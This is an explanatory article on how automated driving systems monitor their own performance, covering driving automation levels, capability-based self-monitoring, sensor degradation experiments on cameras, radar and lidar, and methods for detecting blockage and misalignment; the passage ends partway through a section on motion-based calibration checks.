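# How automated driving systems track their own performance: sensor degradation, runtime monitoring and change after deployment

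## Why a driving system must keep measuring its own performance

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human supervising. Robotaxis and some traffic-jam features in private cars use such systems. Before a company puts an ADS on public roads, it gathers evidence from test drives, simulations and hazard analyses that the system drives safely. Engineers often arrange this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence describes vehicles in a known condition, running one version of the software, in scenes that the testers chose. All three change after release, so the company needs a way to tell whether its vehicles still drive as well as it claimed in the safety case.

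### From sensors to steering

Most driving systems work as a chain. Cameras, radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves) and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw readings. Perception software turns the readings into objects with positions, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead. Prediction software estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning software selects a manoeuvre and a path, and control software converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Errors at one stage can affect every later stage, so if the perception software misses the cyclist, even flawless planning software can choose a path through the cyclist's position.

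*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, compares several newer designs. Some merge prediction with planning, some train everything from prediction to control together, and some keep recognisable modules but pass learned numerical codes between them. These designs make measurement harder, because an engineer can check an output such as "cyclist, 20 metres" against other evidence much more easily than an array of learned numbers.

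*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), which engineers usually call J3016, provides the standard vocabulary for dividing driving tasks between person and system. It defines six levels, starting with Level 0, which has no automation. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. Systems at these two levels are called driver-assistance systems (ADAS), and those at Level 3 and above are called automated driving systems (ADS). A Level 3 system performs the whole "dynamic driving task", meaning everything needed to drive in real time except choices such as the destination, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures, so nobody has to stand by. A Level 5 system can do all this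 at any time, on any road that a human driver could manage.

Below Level 5, every system has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and places it is designed for, such as motorways in slow traffic and fair weather. When an ADS cannot carry on, because something has failed or it is about to leave its ODD, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. Depending on what still works, the vehicle can park on the hard shoulder or stop in its lane. At Level 3 the person may have to bring the vehicle to this state, while at Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to do it alone.

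The levels also determine who monitors performance. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver monitors how well the system is performing; from Level 3 up, the ADS monitors its own performance of the complete driving task. ISO and SAE give the example of a faulty brake caliper that pulls the car to the left. In a Level 2 car, the driver notices and either corrects the steering or switches the feature off. In a Level 4 car, the ADS has to recognise the deviation, correct it and keep driving in a limited way until it reaches a minimal risk condition. The levels are descriptive, though, and set no standard for how good the monitoring must be.

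Much of the public evidence comes from driver-assistance systems, and because of this division of labour, only some of it applies to driverless cars. Findings about how a dirty or misaligned sensor behaves still apply, but a driverless car can't rely on an attentive human to catch the resulting mistakes.

### What changes after approval

A driving system's hardware ages. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a degradation, in which a part still works but less well (such as a camera with a dirty lens), from a failure, in which it stops doing its job (such as a camera without power). According to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026), neither can be fully avoided. Testing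 before release can estimate how often a type of part goes wrong, but it cannot identify which car in a fleet has a bad part on a given day, because each car is exposed to different heat, dirt and knocks.

Even a car with a backup for every component would have to monitor its own performance. In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) consider a car with fully redundant and differently designed sensors, computers, software and actuators. It could outvote a faulty component and drive on as before, so it would have little need for an overall assessment of its own health. They doubt that anyone will build such a car, because of the cost and the physical limits of sensors. They also argue that it would still have to check whether it was inside its operational design domain (ODD) and how close it was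 to the edge. For that it needs a model of its own motion and of the objects and events it can still handle, which redundant components do not provide.

The second source of change is the world outside the car. Public traffic is an open world in which, as Nolte and colleagues put it, "almost anything can happen at any time". Developers declare an ODD to try to close that world by writing down assumptions about what the vehicle will meet. A smaller ODD leaves less room for surprise, though its assumptions can still be wrong. A larger ODD contains too many combinations of conditions to test. A scene with only ten features, each with ten possible values, has ten billion combinations, and testers can drive or simulate only a sample of them. Designers could make the vehicle so cautious that the untested combinations hardly mattered, but it would then be of little use for transport. Roads also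 change after the tests end, as cities rebuild junctions and new kinds of vehicle appear. An ADS will therefore sooner or later receive an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data on which its developers trained and tested it.

Companies also update vehicle software wirelessly (an over-the-air update), and evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one. Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* that even updates that look small can cause problems, because integration tests often expose hidden dependencies between components. A new component can therefore disrupt one that hasn't changed. Retesting catches some of these problems, but designers cannot anticipate every side effect, so the team's project also placed monitors in the running vehicle. A vehicle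 might instead adjust its own models as it drives, but Reuter and colleagues point out that it has to experience an error before it can learn from it, and by then it may be too late.

### A vehicle's model of itself

A driver behind a fogged windscreen slows down, knowing that the view is poor. To do the same, an ADS needs information that its view is poor, in a form its planning software can use. Nolte and colleagues trace the demand for system-wide monitoring in automated vehicles to Ernst Dickmanns in 1987. In 2000 Markus Maurer wrote that a vehicle needs "a model of itself in order to react responsibly". NASA engineers later described a self-aware aircraft as one that can assess its present capabilities and predict its future ones.

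A precise definition for cars was missing until Nolte and colleagues, who work with Maurer at the Technische Universität Braunschweig, supplied two. A vehicle's *self-representation* is the set of explicit internal models of its own properties, which the system can use to work out its current state and assess the actions open to it. These models cover its shape, its dynamics (including any limits that a fault puts on braking or steering), its hardware and software architecture, and its capabilities, each with a measure of performance. *Self-perception* is the process of producing knowledge about that internal state, using both internal sensors and the outward-facing ones that monitor the road.

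Self-awareness in this sense does not imply consciousness. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), which comes from outside the Braunschweig group, similarly defines self-awareness as the degree to which a vehicle can accurately assess its state, capabilities and limitations. Nearly all the difficulty is in making that assessment accurate.

The 2017 paper shows one way to derive performance measures. Nolte and colleagues were designing an unmanned vehicle to protect road workers by following them along the hard shoulder at no more than 10 km/h. One hazard was that the vehicle might drift into motorway traffic. They therefore required it to stay at least 0.28 metres from the left lane marking, and used that requirement to limit the steering controller's overshoot to 0.28 metres. In their terms, following the hard shoulder is a *skill*,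 an activity the system must carry out to meet its goals. The corresponding *ability* is how well the system is currently carrying out that activity. A monitor compares the two during operation, using a measure that can be traced back to the hazard.

This knowledge matters because it restricts what the vehicle may do. Let $A$ be the set of manoeuvres that the vehicle's design allows. The surroundings permit only a subset, $A_{\text{env}}$, and the vehicle's own condition permits only a subset, $A_{\text{int}}$. The admissible actions are those in both:

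$$A_{\text{adm}} = A_{\text{env}} \cap A_{\text{int}}$$

What a sensor fault means for an automated car depends on where the car is and what it is trying to do. Nolte and colleagues illustrate this with two partly blind cars at a junction, both trying to go straight on. One cannot see behind it. It can still cross, but it should avoid braking hard because it cannot tell whether another vehicle is close behind. The other cannot see to its left, which hides one whole arm of the junction, so its only admissible action is to stop. A "sensor fault" warning flag would be the same in both cars, even though they need to respond differently.

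Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) built such a monitor in *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems*. They fed it recorded data from a research vehicle with four wheel motors, in steps of 0.01 seconds, and altered the data to imitate faults. The monitor is a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probable condition of each part determines that of whatever depends on it. For each capability, it outputs a single number, which is roughly the percentage of belief that the capability is in good order.

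When one motor failed, belief in the ability to accelerate fell from 90% to about 63%; when two failed, it fell to about 37%. Poor satellite positioning lowered belief in the vehicle's estimate of its own motion to about 37% at worst. When both kinds of fault occurred together, the score for holding a set speed fell as low as 34% with one failed motor and about 27% with two, while braking was barely affected. The team suggested ruling out any manoeuvre that scores below 50%, which left stopping as the only option.

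This shows that the calculation can run from a motor fault to a choice of manoeuvre. It is much weaker evidence that the numbers are right. Experts wrote the rules that link the parts, the rules apply to only one scenario, and the simulation assumed that the vehicle detected each motor failure instantly. The 50% threshold comes from the symmetry of the scale, not from an estimate of crash risk. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that relying on expert intuition would be "rather critical" in a vehicle intended for release.

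The group's later work replaces the expert rules with data. Reuter and colleagues ran 33,300 simulations on road shapes measured in Braunschweig, with different combinations of weakened steering and drive at the four wheels. They used the results to train a small neural network that predicts how far the car will stray sideways from its planned path, with a range of uncertainty. The cut-off is 0.675 metres, the gap on each side of a 1.96-metre-wide car in an average lane of 3.31 metres. An engineer can compare a predicted distance with how far the car actually strays, which is hard to do with a rating such as "probably bad". But the prediction's statistical guarantee covers only conditions like those in the data, so the monitor also has an out-of-distribution problem.

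It is less clear how well this approach suits designs that merge the links of the chain. A monitor that assesses capabilities one by one is easiest to build when separate modules report on themselves. In Reuter and colleagues' opinion, end-to-end AI systems should also provide interpretable representations of their capabilities, though they expect difficulties specific to each architecture. Industry has adopted at least part of the idea. Schubert and colleagues (2026) cite the robotaxi company Zoox, whose "robot monitor" is meant to maintain an overall assessment of vehicle health across hardware and software, and comparable principles at Waymo. They found no public account of how either company decides what to measure.

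### Three timescales of measurement

Self-perception in this sense mostly concerns the system's present state. Some declines show up only over longer periods, so it helps to separate questions about performance by how long they take to answer.

Over milliseconds to seconds, a driving system must judge whether its current output is trustworthy, without ground truth to check it against. Schubert and colleagues (2026) use the example of a pedestrian at a crossing, where the vehicle cannot directly measure the probability that perception has missed someone. It has to rely on indirect indicators, such as disagreement among several neural networks processing the same scene, or conditions known to affect perception, such as the weather and the time of day. Nolte and colleagues note that deciding to change manoeuvre can take seconds, so critical errors may need a separate fallback that reacts much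 faster.

Measurements kept over days to months can show whether a particular vehicle is getting worse. A camera that slowly turns in its mount may produce images that each look normal, so finding the drift requires comparing records over time. SAE International's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) allows an evaluator to add up driving measurements over a period on the road to monitor a vehicle's performance. Someone then has to decide how much change is too much, because no vehicle drives identically every day. A 2026 proposal to amend the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* of UNECE, the United Nations body for vehicle rules, refers to changes "beyond expected variability or acceptable degradation", which requires someone to have measured the expected variability.

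A manufacturer needs to know whether its fleet as a whole is getting worse from one software release to the next. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, recommends metrics to help a manufacturer decide whether to deploy a Level 4 or 5 fleet and to monitor it afterwards (AVSC, 2021). Such a metric becomes a safety performance indicator when the company ties it to a claim in its safety case and gives it a threshold.

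Pooling data from many vehicles is the only practical way to detect rare errors. Suppose a new release causes a dangerous mistake once in every million kilometres. A car that covers 50,000 kilometres a year would make that mistake about once in 20 years, and nothing in its own records would look unusual. A thousand such cars would make it about 50 times a year. But pooling can also hide a problem in a single car, such as a loose camera, because one car's bad results barely change the fleet average.

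## How cameras, radar and lidar degrade in use

A loose camera is one of many problems that can worsen a single car's view of the road. This sensor degradation can last for one muddy journey or for the rest of the car's life. Its causes differ between cameras, radar and lidar because they measure in different ways.

### How each sensor measures

A camera is a passive sensor that only receives light, which comes from the sun or lamps and mostly bounces off objects before reaching the lens. Software uses brightness and colour to work out what the objects are and how far away they are. Cars rely mainly on cameras to find lane markings.

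Radar and lidar are active sensors, which send out a signal and time its echo. If a signal travelling at the speed of light $c$ returns after a time $t$, the object that reflected it is at a distance

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

Car radar often works at about 24 or 77 gigahertz. It measures an object's speed from how much the object's motion shifts the frequency of the echo. Radio waves pass through plastic that would block a camera's view, so car makers can hide a radar behind the bumper. Lidar needs a clear window for its laser pulses. It produces a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions, each with the strength of the light that came back.

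Material between the sensor and the object can weaken the signal by absorbing or blocking the waves, or distort it by bending them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy, includes faults that occur without any damage, such as dark materials that return too little laser light, radar echoes that bounce off roadside structures and create ghost objects, and noise from other vehicles' radars and lidars.

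### Blockage, wear and misalignment

Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, found little public research on how sensors hold up in service. They did the study at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In spring 2020 they interviewed experts from four car makers, four suppliers and an automotive services association. Much of what follows comes from those interviews and their review of earlier work.

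Dirt, snow and water cause most temporary losses of sensor performance. Their effect depends on the sensor and on how they are spread over its surface. One expert said that radar can work through snow on the bumper, and that water smeared across the bumper at speed interferes with it more than droplets on a parked car. Raindrops in the air reflect lidar pulses and add false points, while drops on the lidar's window act as small lenses. An expert described cases in which a sensor kept half its range with 75% of its view blocked, so range does not necessarily shrink in proportion to the blocked area.

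In *VALISENS* (2025), a project on cooperative automated driving, a standard object detector's mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for finding and correctly locating objects) fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened. Adding radar helps in bad weather but doesn't remove the problem. In closed-track tests of five vehicles, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) found that rain and ice still affected systems with both radar and camera, though less consistently than they affected a camera-only system.

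Sensor wear builds up slowly and does not go away. Stones pit and scratch the covers, plastics yellow, and salt and humidity corrode the seals that keep moisture out. Dust that reaches a camera's image sensor leaves fixed dark spots. Some parts may wear out before the car does. Stowe and colleagues cite a supplier's specification that lists a life of 10,000 hours or 10 years for certain long-range radars, while the average light vehicle on US roads was 12.1 years old in 2021.

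A bumper protects the radar behind it but can also hide problems that degrade the signal. Grime collects between the two, where the owner can neither see it nor easily clean it off. The plastic can absorb moisture, and a repair shop may add a coat of paint or patch a crack with filler and metal mesh. Even a new bumper can weaken the signal. In one comparison, an aftermarket bumper lowered the radar's signal-to-noise ratio by 1 decibel, or about a fifth, relative to the manufacturer's own. The aftermarket bumper was 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres thicker, which may explain the difference, though the researchers also suspected that it had absorbed more water.

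A sensor that works perfectly can still point the wrong way. A minor collision, a new windscreen or a suspension repair can shift its aim suddenly, and a sagging bumper can do so over years. Even a small angle matters because the position error grows with distance. A sensor turned sideways by an angle $\theta$ misplaces an object at distance $d$ by about $d\tan\theta$. At 100 metres, a one-degree misalignment misplaces the object by about 1.75 metres, roughly half the width of a lane.

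In one test, a team moved a camera from one saloon car to another of similar size without recalibrating it. The camera's new position differed by a few centimetres in height and a few degrees in tilt, and its estimates of a parked car's position were then off by a few metres, with the largest errors at long range. A second sensor does not always correct such an error, because it may search in the wrong place if it is directed by the misaligned camera.

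That was a single comparison, and the driver also weaved more widely on the second pass. The main experiments covered only partial, lasting damage to the signal path. They excluded complete sensor failures, which the industry already detects, as well as incorrect calibration and badly validated over-the-air updates.

### Making damage to order

The researchers collected damaged parts from the road, including a scratched bumper and a slightly misaligned radar covered in insects. These didn't offer enough variety, so the team also made surrogates, which were small coated or treated panels that fit in front of a sensor. For cameras and lidar, they used clear acrylic. Sandblasting imitated heavy pitting and scratching, silicone sealant imitated tree sap, and smoke from a heated plastic bottle imitated the film that plastics give off. Other acrylic panels had tint or shellac on them. For radar,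 they used polyethylene panels with blacktop (a driveway patching compound), clear epoxy, steel-reinforced epoxy, spruce needles, or car-body filler over aluminium mesh. The filler imitated a poor repair or grime behind the bumper.

These ten were the survivors of a longer list. In static tests, the team placed severe versions of each candidate in front of the sensors and recorded a cone, a car, a pedestrian and a speed sign at 20, 40 and 60 metres. For each of several output measures $k$, they took the size of the change from the clean reading, $|\Delta_k|$, and rescaled it to run from 0 (the smallest change in the data) to 1 (the largest). A candidate's score was the weighted sum of these values. Lidar had five measures, each with a weight of 0.2:

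$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{5} 0.2\,\frac{|\Delta_k| - \min|\Delta_k|}{\max|\Delta_k| - \min|\Delta_k|}$$

The team kept candidates that scored high and differed from one another. For radar, steel-reinforced epoxy averaged 57% and filler with mesh 50%. The undegraded category averaged 28%, the same as dirt and scratches, so the method could detect severe damage but not distinguish mild damage from ordinary variation. The team also dropped the pedestrian from all later tests because the lidar return from a person was so weak. This simplified the analysis, but the study therefore offers no evidence on whether a degraded sensor still detects pedestrians.

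### Component tests on a moving car

For the next stage the team mounted two cameras, five radars and four lidars on a frame on the roof of a 2010 Chevrolet Impala. They counted the near and far scans of one radar unit as two radars. A second Impala served as the target. Both cars carried differential GPS, accurate to about 10 centimetres, which gave the true distance between them. In one manoeuvre the test car closed on the moving target and then dropped back. In the other it weaved across half the lane while approaching the parked target. The team ran each manoeuvre at low and higher speeds, with light, medium and heavy versions of the surrogates.

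Sandblasting degraded lidar most clearly. With the target car about 13 metres away, the heaviest sandblasting cut a 128-beam lidar's returns from 2,050 points to 62, and their mean intensity from 24.1 to 4.9. Even light sandblasting cut a cheaper solid-state lidar's returns from about 270 points to 150 at 20 metres.

Among the radar surrogates, filler with mesh had the broadest effect, significantly reducing the number of returns within 45 metres for four of the five radars. The mesh had holes 3 to 4 millimetres wide, and radio waves typically can't pass through holes smaller than their wavelength. The wavelength is 3.9 millimetres at 77 gigahertz and 12.5 millimetres at 24 gigahertz, which explains why the mesh affected the 24-gigahertz radars more. Across the radars, the surrogates changed the strength of the echo more than the measured position, so a damaged radar may report a car in the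 right place but later than it should.

The camera results are weaker. The team analysed only one of the two cameras, because the other produced more raw data than they could process. They report that shellac of every severity stopped this camera from finding the target in three of the four manoeuvres. This finding is doubtful, because their test schedule lists only light shellac for the camera, and in an appendix they attribute its blank results to the camera being unavailable.

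The tests also made detection easier than it is on a road. The track was nearly empty, and for sensors that produce point clouds, the analysis used the GPS position to select the points that belonged to the target car, which a driving system would have to find for itself.

### When damage looked like an improvement

Some measurements improved when the sensor was dirty. For the short-range 24-gigahertz radar, the position error shrank as the filler treatment got heavier, and the heaviest treatment produced more detections of the target than the light or medium ones. Stowe and colleagues suggest that the filler removed weak echoes and left only those from the most reflective parts of the car. The remaining echoes agree more closely, so the measurement looks less uncertain even though the sensor receives less information.

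The same process can raise the average strength of the echoes. In one manoeuvre, light spruce needles raised the target's mean radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects, from about −6 to 8 decibels relative to one square metre. Medium filler lowered it to about −18. A monitor that flagged only weak or scattered readings would have missed the needles.

Heavier coatings did not always degrade sensing more. The solid-state lidar received 495 points from the target with no panel, 428 through light sealant, 454 through medium and 303 through heavy. Sealant bends light as well as blocking it, and in some cases can focus more of it back onto the sensor. In the later vehicle tests, heavy shellac caused fewer lane-detection errors than light or medium shellac, and the team noticed that the heavy panel had fewer air bubbles. "Heavy" referred to the amount of material applied, which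 is only loosely related to how much it disturbed the signal. Most of these comparisons come from single runs, so chance may explain some of the differences.

### Three production cars

In the last stage, the team tested whole vehicles. The three unnamed production cars each combined data from a forward radar and a windscreen camera. The tests covered only driver assistance features, and none of the cars used lidar.

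To test forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, a driver approached a stationary soft dummy car at 25 mph (40 km/h) with a surrogate over the radar and the camera clear. On Vehicles 2 and 3 both features worked in every run. On Vehicle 1 they failed in 6 of 14 degraded runs, always together:

| Material over Vehicle 1's radar | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear epoxy | worked | worked | worked |
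| Blacktop | worked | failed | failed |
| Steel-reinforced epoxy | failed | failed | not run |
| Filler with mesh | worked | worked | failed |
| Spruce needles | worked | worked | failed |

The component tests would not have predicted this pattern. Clear epoxy had significantly reduced the close-range returns of both 77-gigahertz radar units, yet it never disabled Vehicle 1. Blacktop did disable the vehicle, although it had shown no such effect in the component tests. The team tentatively suggests that Vehicle 1's software depends more on the strength of the echo than the software in the other two cars does. A measured loss in a sensor does not translate directly into a loss of safety, because the outcome depends on how the software uses the signal.

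The clean record of Vehicles 2 and 3 is encouraging but covers a narrow case, because the institute's safety committee had recommended testing at the lowest speed that would activate the features. Standard tests with a stopped car go up to 50 mph. A car braking equally hard needs four times the distance to stop when its speed doubles, so its sensors must detect the obstacle from much further away.

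Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, stayed available on all three vehicles with every radar surrogate. The clear camera probably helped, and the software has more time to find and follow a moving car than to react to a stopped one. The team did not test the camera and radar separately, so it could not tell how much each contributed.

For the lane detection tests, the researchers covered the camera instead, on Vehicles 1 and 3 only, with one run per condition at 35 mph. Tint, sealant and shellac badly reduced Vehicle 1's detection of both lane lines. On Vehicle 3, heavy sandblasting and light or medium shellac reduced detection the most. The green tint may have reduced the contrast between line and road, because a single layer let through 75% of green light but only 10% of yellow. Vehicle 1 was a poor baseline, though, because it missed the dashed yellow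 line on its left about 60% of the time even with nothing over the camera.

The cars differed just as much in how well they detected their own faults. The team put the heaviest steel-reinforced panel over Vehicle 1's radar and repeated the braking test. The dashboard showed no error for about three runs, or some 15 minutes, and then reported that cruise control was unavailable and that collision warning and emergency braking were off. Lighter panels of the same material had already disabled collision warning and emergency braking, so the car probably had no emergency braking during those 15 minutes, and the dashboard didn't alert the driver.

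Several manufacturers told the interviewers that they switch a feature off when a health check finds degraded performance, because the driver is responsible for driving safely. In a driverless car, a similar delay would leave the system relying on a sensor that no longer worked well enough.

Vehicle 3 displayed warnings during the braking tests although its braking still worked. Those warnings could count as false alarms or as useful early ones, depending on how close the system was to failing, which the tests did not measure. Vehicle 2 displayed no warnings and braked every time. Its diagnostics may have missed the panel, or they may have correctly classified it as harmless.

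## Detecting sensor blockage, misalignment and drift

In braking tests by Stowe and colleagues, one production car took about 15 minutes to show on its dashboard that its radar was covered. To react faster, a car has to find evidence of sensor faults in data it already collects. That evidence can come from a sensor's electronics, statistics of its output, a model trained to recognise dirt, the car's other sensors, or a map and the car's own motion. Each of these sources misses some faults that another can catch.

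### Electrical self-tests

In the simplest check, a processor inside the sensor compares internal readings with fixed limits and sends a fault code when one falls outside them. These readings include supply voltage, temperature, the speed of a lidar's motor and the arrival times of data packets. They can reveal some of the hardware faults described in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, including a lidar laser that loses power and a radar amplifier that loses gain.

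These readings hardly depend on the road, so traffic and scenery rarely cause false alarms. For the same reason, the test misses faults outside the sensor's housing. A radar behind a badly repaired bumper and a camera on a bent bracket both draw normal current at normal temperatures.

### Signal statistics

Software can rate the quality of a sensor's view by reducing its output to a few numbers and comparing them with the values a clean sensor would produce. For a lidar, the usual numbers are how many points come back and how strong they are. For a camera, they are contrast and sharpness. A common sharpness measure uses a filter that responds to abrupt changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, so a blurred image scores low. Software can also record the distance at which a radar first detects a known target, such as a car the camera has already identified, and check whether that distance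 shrinks over time.

In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) measured how much weather changes these numbers. They worked in a test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, with a rain system that covers 50 by 4 metres. A fixed stand held a 77-gigahertz radar, a 128-line lidar and a camera, and a white Audi Q2 drove towards it from 20 metres away at 15 to 20 km/h. They ran the test in dry air, light rain (16 millimetres an hour), heavy rain (98 millimetres an hour) and fog with about 8 metres of visibility, in both daylight and darkness.

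In dry air the lidar received about 14,000 returns from the ground. Rain cut that to about 8,000 and fog to about 2,000. The radar detected the car in all conditions, but it also detected raindrops up to about 5 metres away in light rain and 11 metres away in heavy rain.

Fog degraded the lidar and the camera most, yet it improved some of their readings, as some coatings did in the tests by Stowe and colleagues. The lidar's average intensity was highest in fog because droplets right in front of it sent back strong echoes. The camera's images were brightest and had the most contrast in daylight fog.

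The team's own monitor combines several statistics using fuzzy logic, a system of rules with graded terms such as "if sharpness is low and contrast is moderate, quality is poor". They chose fuzzy logic over a neural network because engineers can inspect the rules. They tuned the rules with a genetic algorithm, which improves them by repeated variation and selection, to reproduce labels of "good", "moderate" and "poor". The labels reflected how well each sensor had captured the test car. The camera labels, for example, were based on an object detector's confidence and the overlap between its box and the car's true position. The lidar and radar have separate rules for every two metres of distance.

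In one foggy lidar frame, the monitor rated the data good close to the sensor and worse further away. It rated a foggy daytime camera frame good and a foggy night-time one moderate. Sezgin and colleagues present these as examples and give no error rate. Their baseline of 14,000 lidar returns was valid because the floor of the hall never changed. On a road, the number of returns falls when a car leaves a street of houses for open fields, so a working lidar can produce the same count as a partly blocked one.

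*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) describes a way to learn the baseline instead. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, learns from healthy lidar data only. Its input is a sliding window of measurements, including how the points fill small blocks of space, how strong the returns are and how the car is moving. The monitor outputs the size of the difference between the rebuilt sequence and the real one, which grows when the lidar degrades. The method needs no labelled failures, which are scarce, and it can detect a decline that develops over many scans. But the difference can also grow when a healthy lidar enters a landscape missing from the training data.

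*Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm for Automated Driving Systems* (Darab and Witcher, 2023) describes an earlier project, for the US university research centre Safe-D, that trained a network on both healthy and degraded signals. The team selected 100 crashes and near-crashes from recordings of everyday driving, rebuilt them in simulation and varied them to make more than 1,000 events. They added the effects of rain, modelled from track measurements, to the lidar and radar signals. They then turned each signal into an image of its frequencies over time and retrained GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, to distinguish ordinary noise from degradation.

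The network correctly classified 70.37% of the events held back from training. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because the two classes were equally large. The team then replayed events step by step to measure how quickly the network reacted, but stopped after 44 events because the network did so badly. They mostly blame the small training set.

Darab and Witcher also concluded that a detector needs to respond within one second, because in most of the recorded crashes the driver began to react less than a second before impact. That is a sensible target for sudden glare or a splash of mud, but a detector has far more time to respond to a cover that yellows over several years.

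### Recognising dirt on a lens

A soiling classifier runs a camera image through a neural network trained on labelled pictures from clean and dirty lenses. It labels the whole image, each tile of a grid or each pixel. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) reviews the main developments in soiling detection. SoilingNet recognised several types of dirt, and TiledSoilingNet gave finer-grained results on the small computers found in cars. DirtyGAN generated artificial dirt for training, which raised detection accuracy by 18%.

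*Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) found that labelling every pixel works better than labelling tiles. It also found that WoodScape, a dataset researchers use to train and compare these classifiers, has some imprecise labels and leaks information between its training and test images. A network can therefore score well on the test partly by memorising training images, so earlier results on WoodScape may overstate how well a classifier would work on a new car. On a much smaller, corrected subset, the pixel method reached comparable results after much less training.

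Real dirty lenses are hard to collect in quantity, so researchers also add dirt to clean images. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) takes the outline of a real soiling pattern and softens its edges to make a mask $M'$, with values from 0 (clear) to 1 (covered). It then blurs the covered part of the image $I$ with a filter $G_\sigma$ and adds it back to the clear part:

$$I' = I \circ (1 - M') + G_\sigma * (I \circ M')$$

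Here $\circ$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $*$ means applying the filter. The formula spreads light but removes almost none of it, so it imitates mist or a thin film much better than mud. A classifier that passes this test could still fail on an opaque splash.

*VALISENS* combines recordings from reliability tests, public driving data and physically created faults. Its classifier outputs a fault class, such as bad weather, a blocked lens or a defective image sensor, for the software that merges the sensor data. The fall in object detection described earlier came from a separate road test with clear, broken and leaf-covered lenses. The two results measure different things, because a classifier can label a blocked lens correctly without estimating how many objects the car will miss.

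### Comparing sensors with one another

A misaligned sensor's own image can look normal, so the car has to compare it with something else.

The stored calibration gives each sensor's position and direction. With it, software can take an object that the lidar has found and predict where the object should appear in the camera image. The gap between the predicted and actual positions is called a residual. Suppose one sensor has shifted sideways by $s$ and turned sideways by an angle $\theta$, known as a yaw error. At distance $d$ the sideways gap is then

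$$g(d) = s + d\tan\theta$$

A sensor yaw error of 0.5 degrees shifts an object's measured position by about 0.09 metres at a distance of 10 metres, and by about 0.87 metres at 100 metres, a quarter of the width of a typical motorway lane. If the sensor has only moved sideways, the error is the same at every distance. Software can therefore distinguish the two faults by comparing the residuals of near and far objects.

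A single residual means little, because the sensors may take their measurements at slightly different moments, and a car crossing at 20 metres a second moves 0.2 metres in 10 milliseconds. Software may also match the wrong two objects, especially in dense traffic. An average over many objects is more useful, but it takes time to build up, and on an empty road there may be nothing to match.

*Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks the calibration between a lidar and a camera without matching individual objects. The software uses the stored calibration to project the lidar points into the camera image. One small neural network converts the image into a grid of numerical codes, and another does the same for the projected points. In training, the networks learned to produce similar codes at each grid position when the image and points were aligned,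 and different codes when they were misaligned. A final network takes both grids and outputs the probability that the calibration is wrong.

The team trained the system on 39,011 frames of KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, and tested it on another 4,541. They created the misalignments by altering the calibration. For rotations of 0.5 to 1 degree, the system caught 98% of the errors with no false alarms. Each check took 26.5 milliseconds, but that was on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. The system also caught 88% to 93% of errors in the camera's internal settings, such as its focal length, although it had not been trained on such errors.

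A perfect record on 4,541 frames is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as about one in 1,500, even if every frame counts as independent evidence. At ten checks a second, that would be 24 false alarms an hour, so a car would need several alarms in agreement before it acted. In the training data, Tahiraj and colleagues also treated rotations of up to 0.3 degrees as acceptable and started the misaligned class at 0.5 degrees, so a slowly turning sensor would pass through a range on which the system had not been trained.

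A mismatch between two sensors does not show which one moved. If sensor A has turned by an angle $a$ and sensor B by $b$, their average angular residual is $a - b$, which is the same whether A turned left or B turned right by the same angle. A third sensor, C, helps because if only A has moved, its residuals with B and C both change, while the residual between B and C does not. But if all three turn together, perhaps because they share a bent roof rack, every residual remains zero.

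In *FlowCalib*, Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026) show why it matters which sensor has moved. They tested four object detectors with either the lidar turned by 3 degrees or the camera turned by 3 degrees the other way, so the mismatch between the sensors was identical. Detection fell sharply with the turned lidar and hardly at all with the turned camera, because these detectors rely mostly on lidar to locate objects. They also point out that many automatic calibration methods always adjust the lidar to fit the camera. If the camera moved, this introduces an error into the lidar's calibration, which was correct.

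### Comparing a sensor with the car's motion or a map

The system can also check a sensor's alignment against the car's own motion, without a second camera or lidar. When a car drives straight ahead at speed $v$, stationary objects should appear to move straight backwards. If its lidar has a yaw error $\theta$, they also appear to move sideways at $v\sin\theta$. At 20 metres a second, an error of 0.5 degrees produces a sideways speed of about 0.17 metres a second.

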